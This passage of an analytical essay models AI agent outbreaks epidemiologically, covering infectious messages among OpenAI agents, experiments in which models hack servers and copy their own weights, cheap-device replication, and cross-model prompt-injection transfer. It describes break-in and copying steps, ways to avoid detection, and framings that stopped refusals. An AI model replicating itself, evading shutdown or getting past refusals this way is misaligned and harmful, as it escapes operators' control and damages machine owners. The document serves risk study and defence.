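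Messages also changed what agents did. Seven minutes after one mailbox appeared, another agent inspected it, wrote in its reasoning that it would use the same convention, and created its own mailbox. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

The most plausible explanation is that common inputs made a large group of agents susceptible and led them to the same place, and that contagion then turned most of them toward Hugging Face. The two causes overlap somewhat, because a post that hundreds of agents read is itself a common input. It also counts as contagion because another agent wrote the post and its readers went on to write more.

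Investigators could separate the explanations by rerunning the test in a sealed environment, with the same model and tasks, and giving randomly chosen agents access to the board at different times. If contagion is responsible, agents should change their behavior soon after they gain access. If the cause is a common input, the change should depend on their task or launch time and also occur in agents that never see the board. If boards and attacks appear at a steady rate among agents that have no contact with each other, that would point to independent discovery.

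Wu and colleagues propose a similar experiment, which would vary the connections between agents and record what each one reads and does next. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed much of this record for the July incident, but OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the attack, so the researchers had no proper comparison group of agents that never saw the board.

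## AI models that copy themselves onto new machines

The agents in the July incident exchanged messages, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. A model that copies itself also transfers its weights to another machine, and the copy can keep running after the operator shuts down the original. In 2026, researchers at Palisade Research, the University of Toronto and Anthropic each tested parts of this process on machines they had set up. They all told the models to spread, so the results show what models can do when asked, but not how likely they are to try it unasked.

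### How carrying a model changes the equations

Slammer fit into a packet of 404 bytes. The largest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Sending it takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second, and the new machine then has to load the model and start it. If an agent works on one target at a time and each attempt takes T hours, its contact rate c is 1/T. At best, the agent can try a few machines an hour, whereas a machine infected with Slammer tried thousands of addresses per second.

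The new machine also has to be able to run what it receives. Any vulnerable web server could run Code Red, but a large model needs GPUs, the specialized processors used for AI, and most machines don't have them. The susceptible share is therefore a product, s = hv, where h is the share of machines that can run the model and v is the share of those that the agent could break into. Early in an outbreak, each copy produces

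βs = qhv/T

new copies per hour, where q is the chance that an attempt on a suitable machine succeeds.

Both of these differences slow the worm down, but a third helps it. The author of a classic worm chooses the method of attack in advance, while an AI agent can examine each machine for weaknesses. Suppose each of ten flaws is present in 10 percent of machines, independently of the others. A worm that uses one flaw can enter 10 percent of machines, and none once everybody has patched that flaw. An agent that can use all ten could enter 65 percent, and still 61 percent after everybody had patched one. The agent is less reliable, though, since q was 1 for Code Red, while the agents in these experiments often failed.

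Cleanup is also less permanent when an agent can adapt to its target. Patching a machine made it immune to Code Red, as in the SIR model. If an agent can return through a different flaw, a patched machine is still susceptible, as in the SIS model. The removal rate γ also depends on individual owners, because the model's developer has no access to the machines the model has taken over.

### Fudan's and Palisade's copying tests

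Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves when no break-in was needed. In their first experiments, Llama 3.1 70B produced a running copy of itself on a separate file system in 50 percent of trials and Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90 percent, according to the essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, which also finds gaps in the statistics. In a later Fudan experiment, a model less than half that size succeeded 70 percent of the time. The models already had access to the place where the copy would run, so these rates don't measure v.

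Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, tested whether an agent could also break into the new machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single prompt and a target server with one deliberately planted weakness. The agent had to gain control of the server, copy the model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models can't reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

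| Model directing the attack | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

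The rates without refusals better indicate what an attacker could achieve with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), because further training can remove the refusals. In these tests, presenting the task as a competition or a safety evaluation was sometimes enough to prevent refusals.

For most models, breaking into the target was easier than copying themselves onto it. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 percent. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after the break-in to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context space, which better supporting software might fix.

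The researchers tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B could copy themselves again by saving successful copies and running them against new targets. The success rate was 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third. This decline doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation, because the copies had the same weights as the original and the targets had different weaknesses.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, an average of 54 minutes each, with no human help after the first prompt. If each step had the 33 percent chance of success measured earlier, a chain of three would succeed about once in 28 tries. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but the success rates are a better guide to how often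 one would happen.

Air and colleagues report that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. With T at one hour and q at 0.33, the number of copies would double every 2.1 hours if every target were suitable. If only one machine in 100 were suitable, and the agent spent an hour on each machine before finding out, the number would double about every nine days. Every target in the test was suitable because it had the necessary GPU, had no defensive software, stored login details where the agent could find them, and was named in the prompt. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs would probably be the main bottleneck in reality, but they did not test that step.

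### The Toronto worm on 33 machines

The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer GPUs because only infected machines that have one run the model. The others run just the agent's program and send its queries to a machine that has the model. A cheap camera can therefore spread the worm even though it could never run the model. In the equation, h no longer limits s, but the copies have to share the computing power the worm has captured, which can limit c.

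The researchers released the worm in a mock company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and household-type devices. Five of the machines were treated as having GPUs. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days and began with one agent on one machine. The agent started with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses.

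On average, the agents correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and copied themselves to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (The paper also says that the worm took control of 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses the agents identified.) The longest chains reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

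Individual attempts succeeded much less often than these totals suggest. The agent gained full control of its target in 44 percent of attempts and copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it controlled. When a break-in failed, it was usually because the agent had identified the right weakness but made errors in the code it then wrote. The worm made up for these failures because new copies could retry machines that earlier copies had failed to break into.

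The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls each target required. Growth was roughly linear at first, although a worm whose copies all find new victims should grow exponentially. The network's small size may be part of the reason. Agents reserved their targets so that no two would attack the same machine, and by the time 20 machines carried the worm, only 13 were left, most of them presumably difficult to infect. Copies would compete less for targets in a network of thousands, so the five-day figure is a poor basis for predicting a larger outbreak.

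The main experiment also did not transfer the model's weights. To run several networks at once, the researchers ran the model for all the agents on a shared pool of GPUs, which they acknowledge may have made the spread look faster. In a separate test, copying to real GPU machines worked in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

The Palisade and Toronto experiments each simplified a different part of self-copying. Air and colleagues gave their agents simple targets but left them to work out how to install the model. Guan and colleagues' agents faced a wide range of weaknesses, but the researchers gave them ready-made tools for installing new copies because the agents kept making mistakes without these tools. Neither experiment measured how often a worm would succeed if it had to break into varied targets and install itself unaided.

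### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

A worm that needs GPUs can run its model on only a small share of the world's machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic conclude that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. Their evidence comes from separate experiments, each covering part of the process.

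In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at this setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

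An increase of this size could turn a failing outbreak into a growing one. If each copy tries to set up two others during its life, and setup is the only step that can fail, R0 rises from 0.9 to 1.7. None of the classic worms in the earlier sections improved by themselves as they spread, though their authors sometimes released better versions. An outbreak with an R0 of 0.9 could still die out before the copies' notes were good enough to help.

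For another experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, or very roughly a thousand words an hour. A model small enough to fit on one box would be far less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with as much memory as one TV box and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

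The spreading test used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, set up to behave like Android devices. An agent on one machine had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent.

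The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that they also ran the model that directed the copying on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. This second simplification seems more serious. Zhou and Freeman say the worm's main danger is that defenders would have no central point to shut off, but switching off one server would have ended the spread in this test.

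Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from how quickly small open-weight models had improved and calculated that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, a date they describe as rough. The Palisade results are consistent with fast progress. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, while its successor of the same size did so in 13 percent of attempts. But a small model that matched GLM-5.2 in this test would still have to get past real logins, and one with 26 billion parameters would need about 15 TV boxes to run on.

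Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had been instructed to spread, and that nothing protected the target machines. The researchers wrote, as quoted by Saxton, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

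Whether a model was ordered to copy itself matters if the concern is that it might escape by its own choice. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations, even though measured success at related tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The orders matter much less if a person releases the worm on purpose, since that person would give the same orders.

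### Mirai and a doubling time of days

Kurtzer's point about unprotected machines is weaker for household devices than for company servers. In 2016 the Mirai worm spread through home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying a short list of factory-set passwords that owners had never changed. Antonakakis and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that the worm infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The infected population leveled off at 200,000 to 300,000, then peaked at about 600,000 in late November, when a new variant attacked a second weakness in some routers. Exploiting this additional weakness raised s, and an adaptive agent would routinely raise s in the same way.

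Antonakakis and colleagues give an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, which, like some of the figures for Code Red and Slammer, should be read with caution. It seems to be an average that assumes a single starting device, because growing from one device to 65,000 in 20 hours takes 16 doublings of 75 minutes each. But 834 devices were already scanning within the first minute. Starting from 834, the average doubling time over the 20 hours was about 3.2 hours, with much faster growth at the start.

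As with the first Code Red, restarting an infected device removed Mirai but left the weakness in place, so the worm could reinfect the device immediately. The SIS model would therefore predict the plateau, although the number of vulnerable devices and competition from rival malware also affected it.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator built on small models to spread much more slowly than this, with a doubling time of days. A rough calculation shows why that is plausible. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target. If one target takes 300 calls and the model writes 200 tokens in each, the 15 TV boxes would need 43 hours to generate the text for that target, not counting the time to read input. Running a second copy of the model would require capturing 15 more boxes, which would take almost four weeks if the agent had to work out each one from scratch. A doubling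 time of a few days therefore requires a faster model, or boxes similar enough that the agent can reuse the method that worked on the first.

| Infected devices, starting from one | Doublings | Doubling every 75 minutes | Doubling every 2 days | Doubling every 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 8 hours | 13 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 17 hours | 27 days | 66 days |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 21 hours | 33 days | 83 days |

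If the worm doubled every two days, defenders would have about 33 days before it reached 100,000 devices, compared with less than a day at Mirai's published pace. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, by which time the worm would have reached only about 32 devices.

To keep spreading, a slow worm also needs devices to stay infected for longer. If no infections are removed, a two-day doubling time means that each infected device infects 0.35 others per day. R0 is then above 1 only if a device stays infected for more than 2.9 days on average. At Mirai's early pace, the threshold would be 1.8 hours. If restarting a TV box cleared the infection, unplugging it every night could stop the slow worm but would barely affect the fast one.

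Few owners would do this without a reason, and a worm that saved itself to the device's storage would survive a restart. Conficker infections fell by less than 1 percent a week even though providers were warning their customers. If owners of household devices are no more attentive, a worm that takes days to double could still cause a large outbreak, and Zhou and Freeman's worry that it would be hard to eradicate seems reasonable.

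### Patching and conspicuous transfers

Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw will no longer stop a worm of this kind, because the agent can look for another way in. Their experiment supports this for the network they built. The machines had many different weaknesses, including poor settings and guessable passwords that no software patch would fix, and the worm spread through most of them. Agents that could look up public descriptions of flaws also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three additional machines, whose flaws were published after the model's training ended. An owner who takes weeks to install a patch, as many did with Code Red, would be exposed for most of that time.

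But every machine in the network had at least one weakness, every machine could reach every other, and no security software was running. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the layout as a worst case. If only 5 percent of the machines in a real network had a weakness that the agent could use, the worm would spend most of its time on targets it could never enter. Slammer spread quickly even though nearly all of its attempts failed, because each took a fraction of a millisecond. An agent that needs hours for each target can't spread quickly with that many failures, unless it has a fast way to tell which machines are worth attacking.

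Other skeptics argue that the models' size makes self-copying difficult. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can't feasibly copy itself for now because it needs too many resources. Skeptics also told the magazine that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Copying 119 gigabytes within an hour means sending more than 260 megabits per second continuously, which would stand out in most offices.

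It would stand out much less in a company that works with AI. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine there, and such companies are also the ones most likely to have GPUs. In some of their runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the infected machine, which looks like ordinary use of a public website. (It also gives defenders a central point, since Hugging Face could refuse the download.)

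The Toronto design weakens the objection further, because 28 of its 33 machines would never receive the weights. Those machines would have to keep sending questions to a machine with a GPU, though, and a TV or printer that exchanges messages with an unfamiliar server all day is also suspicious. The GPUs were outside the company's network at the start of the experiment, so a firewall that blocked unapproved outside connections might have stopped the worm before it captured a GPU inside. The prototype did not try to hide and left recognizable traces, but Guan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could have the agent conceal them.

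### GovAI's survey on AI-assisted worms

AI could also make worms more dangerous by helping people write ordinary worms that contain no AI. Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) about this possibility. Each round of the survey had 17 to 21 respondents.

The survey centered on what the report calls elite exploits, which give an attacker a high level of remote control over widely used software and spread without anyone having to click on something. WannaCry and NotPetya both used the same one. The respondents broadly agreed with Halstead and Righetti that developing such an exploit is much harder than any other part of making a destructive worm, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. This difficulty keeps less skilled attackers from launching major outbreaks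 today. Individual hackers regularly launched them between 1998 and 2005, when software was easier to attack.

Respondents compared two scenarios for 2026. In the first, AI made no further progress. In the second, a study had found that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work with AI's help, and the models were freely available without safeguards. The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage was roughly three times as high in the second scenario. Median expected damage for the year was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. A separate calculation multiplied estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. It put the increase at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the first major attack alone.

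Halstead and Righetti stress that, with so few respondents, these numbers are useful mainly for their order of magnitude. The respondents agreed fairly well on the overall size of the risk but disagreed about its components, especially how willing governments would be to release such a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before the arrival of Claude Mythos, which was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. When they wrote their report, they did not think AI had reached this level, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it.

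The flaws planted for the Toronto worm included the one that WannaCry and NotPetya had used, but the worm also got into machines through more ordinary weaknesses, so it did not depend on an elite exploit. In the equation, an elite exploit gives a worm a large v, a q close to 1 and a T of seconds. An adaptive agent can also achieve a large v, but with a q below one half and a T of hours. If AI makes elite exploits easier to develop, an outbreak as fast as WannaCry becomes more likely, and the worm could spread without carrying a model.

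## Which parameters decide how fast and how far an outbreak goes

Doubling times in the cases so far range from a few seconds to more than a day. Some faults reached millions of machines but had no doubling time. Where a published doubling time conflicts with other figures for the same outbreak, the table gives both.

| Outbreak | Route | Doubling time | Number reached | What limited growth | Basis |
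|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | random scanning | about 23 minutes | 359,000 machines | patching and congestion, then a built-in stop date | measured, doubling time fitted |
| Slammer, 2003 | random scanning | about 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 machines | full network links, then a shortage of targets | measured |
| Witty, 2004 | random scanning and a starting list | about 4 minutes | at most 12,000 machines | shortage of targets | measured, doubling time calculated |
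| Conficker, from 2008 | scanning, USB sticks, shared folders | not established | millions of machines | slow cleanup, old computers going out of use | measured |
| Mirai, 2016 | factory-set passwords | 75 minutes, or 3.2 hours from its real starting size | about 600,000 devices | number of weak devices, restarts, rival malware | measured |
| WannaCry, 2017 | leaked attack code | 1.2 hours, or 24 minutes from a single machine | 230,000 machines | registration of one web address | estimated |
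| CrowdStrike, 2024 | central update | none | 8.5 million machines | withdrawal after 78 minutes | estimated |
| npm worm, November 2025 | stolen publishing tokens | not established | 754 packages, over 350 accounts | removal by the registry | measured |
| Agent Smith, 2024 | picture passed on in paired chats | at least 1.7 rounds | nearly all of one million agents | shortage of targets | simulated |
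| *AgentWorm*, 2026 | messages, web pages, add-ons | 0.43 cycles for the easiest model to infect | 95–97% of 40,000 agents | assumed cleaning of 5% per cycle | projected from measured success rates |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | shared message board | 31 minutes for three hours, later 29 hours | about 1,200 agents | launch schedule, then the end of many runs | measured from reconstructed logs |
| Palisade self-copying test, 2026 | break-in and transfer of weights | 2.1 hours if every target is suitable | a chain of three copies | size of the demonstration | projected from measured success rates |
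| Toronto worm, 2026 | break-ins adapted to each machine | none, growth roughly linear | 20 of 33 machines | failed break-ins, few targets left | measured in a test network |

Fast outbreaks were not always large. Witty doubled about six times as fast as Code Red but infected a thirtieth as many machines, because few machines ran the software it attacked. The CrowdStrike update didn't spread between machines, yet it reached more machines than Code Red, Slammer, Witty, Mirai and WannaCry combined.

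The sizes are also a poor guide to how far each outbreak would have spread on its own, because several stopped before they ran out of targets. Among the outbreaks of infectious messages, only the July incident has a doubling time in minutes or hours.

### Changing one parameter at a time

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an agent, all susceptible, with β at 0.5 per hour and γ at 0.1 per hour. Cleaned copies can be infected again, as in the SIS model. The next table shows an outbreak that starts from one infected copy, then how it differs when we change one thing at a time.

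| Change | R0 | Doubling time | Until 1,000 are infected | Infected after 24 hours | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 12,500 | 80,000 |
| β doubled | 10 | 46 minutes | 8 hours | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| susceptible share halved | 2.5 | 4.6 hours | 46 hours | 37 | 30,000 |
| γ doubled | 2.5 | 2.3 hours | 23 hours | 1,300 | 60,000 |
| 100 infected at the start | 5 | 1.7 hours | 6 hours | 76,000 | 80,000 |

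Halving the susceptible share, s, makes the outbreak take almost three times as long to reach 1,000 copies, because the growth rate, βs − γ, falls from 0.4 to 0.15 per hour. Doubling γ also halves R0 but lowers the growth rate only to 0.3 per hour. One outbreak can therefore grow twice as fast as another with the same R0.

An outbreak's speed depends on the difference between βs and γ, while whether it grows at all depends on their ratio. To prevent growth, the company would have to cut β or s to a fifth of its value, or raise γ fivefold.

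Far above the threshold, the long-run level is close to s, so doubling β raises it only from 80,000 to 90,000. Halving the contact rate slows the outbreak exactly as much as halving s, but leaves the long-run level at 60,000 instead of 30,000. In the SIR model, R0 and s also determine the total number of infections.

In the equations, starting with 100 infected copies instead of one only puts the outbreak about eleven and a half hours ahead. But it also makes the outbreak very unlikely to die out by chance, which would happen 20 percent of the time with a single initial case.

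Early in an outbreak, the number of infected copies grows exponentially, so each hour of delay adds more infections than the hour before. In the unchanged example, the sixth hour adds about four infected copies and the twenty-first adds about 1,300. The total is about 120 after 12 hours and about 12,500 after 24. Because the number infected early on depends on the growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed, halving the response time helps about as much as halving the growth rate.

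The size of the fleet matters much less, because the time an outbreak takes to reach a given share of the fleet grows only with the logarithm of fleet size. With a million copies instead of 100,000, the outbreak still reaches 1,000 copies after about 17 hours, and it reaches half its long-run level after 34 hours instead of 28. This six-hour difference is ln 10 divided by the growth rate. But the first case would occur in a tenth of the time on average, because the larger fleet makes ten times as many decisions.

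### When some agents have far more contacts

These calculations assume that every copy has the same number of contacts. Many real networks have hubs, members with far more connections than the rest, and an infection can persist in such a network at transmission rates too low to sustain it in a network without hubs.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) used hubs to explain a puzzle in the records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks, but a type of virus typically survived for 6 to 14 months while infecting only a tiny share of computers. In the ordinary SIS model, these viruses could stay rare for so long only if they were all just above the threshold, which is very unlikely.

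In a scale-free network, the share of members with k connections falls as a power of k, such as 1/k³. Most members have few connections, but a few have an enormous number. Let λ be the rate at which the infection crosses a single connection, divided by the removal rate. In the steady state, a member with k connections is infected with probability

ρ_k = kλΘ/(1 + kλΘ),

where Θ is the chance that a given connection leads to an infected member. A hub catches the infection more easily because it has more connections, and it passes the infection to more members for the same reason. The number of connections therefore counts twice, and the infection persists only if

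λ > ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩,

where the brackets mean an average over all members. If everyone has ten contacts, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. Now suppose that, among 10,000 agents, 100 have 406 contacts each and the others have six. The average is still ten, but the average of the squares rises to 1,684 and the threshold falls to about 0.006. The infection could persist even if it crossed each connection 17 times more slowly than in the uniform network.

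In an infinitely large scale-free network with an exponent of 3 or less, the average squared number of connections is infinite, so there is no epidemic threshold. Weak infections can therefore persist, but they remain rare. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, every member had at least m = 3 connections and the average was six. The infected share there is roughly 2e^(−1/(mλ)), where λ is the spreading rate. When λ is 0.05, about a quarter of one percent of members are infected. The same infection would die out in a uniform network where every member has six connections. This result matches the old viruses, which were rare but lasted for months.

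In a real fleet, even the largest hub has a limited number of connections, and this restores the threshold. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, the same two physicists calculated that the threshold in this kind of network is about 2/(m ln N) for N members. With m = 3, it is 0.058 for 100,000 members and 0.041 for 10 million, so an infection with λ = 0.05 would die out in the smaller network and persist in the larger one. Fleet size barely affects how long an outbreak takes, but in a network with hubs it can determine whether the outbreak lasts. When the exponent is 2.5, very large hubs are more common, and the threshold for a network of 10,000 members is close to a tenth of that for a uniform network.

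An operator can't work out the epidemic threshold from the number of hubs alone, because it also depends on other details of the network. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, infections behave as they do in a uniform network only if the exponent is above 4. *Cumulative Merging Percolation and the epidemic transition of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model* (2019) reports that with exponents of 3.5 and 4 the threshold still falls as the network grows, though more slowly than an earlier theory predicted. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* describes a highly structured type of scale-free network that keeps a threshold at any size.

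For agents, a hub could be a shared message board, a registry of add-ons or an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others). The July incident had both a board and orchestrators. The most prominent orchestrator appointed some agents as recruiters, and these persuaded others to take part in risky experiments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20 percent of all assignments on July 9 but only about 5 percent by July 11. Over those two days other agents took the lead, but the board stayed the same.

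The threshold formula assumes that every connection carries the infection at the same rate, however many connections a member has. This fits a board, where one post can reach a thousand readers as easily as ten. It fits less well for an orchestrator that has to write to each agent separately. If every agent could send only a fixed number of messages per hour, an infected hub would infect no more agents than any other infected agent, and hubs would no longer lower the threshold.

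### The software monoculture argument

Contacts determine which copies an infection can reach, and s depends on how many of them share the weakness. In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that the world's computers had become dangerously alike. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Spare machines protect against random faults, they wrote, but not against an attack that works on all of them. They compared the remedy, using more varied software, to farmers planting more than one crop.

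The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gives two reasons why common software suffers more infections: attackers prefer it, and each attempt to spread is more likely to find a vulnerable machine. Only the second effect is part of s, as the first increases the number of outbreaks that start.

AI agents can be just as uniform. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed academic systems that trade with language models and found that 12 of 15 used models from the GPT-4 family.

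Critics of the 2003 report mostly accepted that uniformity is risky but doubted the remedy. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith noted that airlines standardize their fleets to save money, even though a design defect could ground every plane. Bradner (2004) agreed that an organization using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. In the example with 100,000 copies, three equally common models with separate weaknesses would delay the thousandth infection from 17 hours to about 105. The outbreak would still grow, because s would be a third, which is above the threshold of a fifth.

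Bruce Schneier helped write the 2003 report but later found three flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. He added that maintaining several systems well takes more expertise, and that two systems are little better than one. Copies of a hosted agent probably differ less than those computers did, since one company controls their weights, their updates and often their prompts. Variety is therefore less likely to limit an outbreak among them.

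*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to give its staff nearly identical desktop computers. The workshop concluded that identical machines are safer against attacks on bad settings, because experts can perfect a single configuration, but more vulnerable to attacks on flaws in the software itself. It recommended keeping the uniform desktops but randomly varying the software's internal layout on each machine, so that an attack would usually crash a program instead of taking it over.

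The same distinction applies to agents. The OpenClaw users who left the sandbox off had a settings problem, and a safer default for everyone would have helped them more than variety. A message that exploits how one model follows instructions is closer to a software flaw.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Geer and colleagues could assume that competing operating systems had mostly different flaws. That assumption is weaker for language models from different companies, because they learn from much of the same text.

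*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked a wrong option at random. On another set the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

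Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, an applicant would have a 0.3 percent chance of getting no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got none.

More recent results are similar:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. If their errors are equally large, averaging the three reduces the error variance by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for independent forecasters.
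- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 91 percent, although at least one model was right on 98 percent.
- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding by Nogueira and colleagues that combining models for programming work brought less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

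Choosing models for variety slightly reduces shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well their answers compress together. Groups of five chosen for variety gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable random groups. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is modest partly because the models they tested differ so little.

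### How much a second model would lower s

Shared wrong answers are only indirect evidence about outbreaks, because two models could make the same mistake about Colombian law and still react differently to an infectious message. Researchers get more direct evidence when they take a prompt injection that worked on one model and try it on another.

The largest of these tests began as a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ran a similar test on agents that browse the web, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text that a computer had optimized against one small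 model.

| Attacks that had worked on | Tried on | Share that also worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, computer-optimized text | larger Qwen models | 22–36% |
| Qwen3-4B, computer-optimized text | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | other models | 39% on average |
| GPT-5 | other models | 82.5% on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | other models | 44–81%, depending on the model |

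Attacks that work on a resistant model usually work on less resistant ones too, but not the reverse. One attack template, which tells the agent that the situation is a simulation, worked with small changes on 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

These percentages are shares of attacks, not of copies. Suppose a company runs half of its 100,000 copies on each of two models, and a message that infects one model has a 60 percent chance of also working on the other. In 60 percent of outbreaks, both models are susceptible, so having a second model hardly slows the infection, which reaches 1,000 copies in about 17 hours. In the other 40 percent, s is 0.5 and reaching 1,000 copies takes about 46 hours. Setting s to the average of 0.8 would be misleading because it hides this difference. An attacker can make the faster outbreak more likely by testing a message on both models before releasing it.

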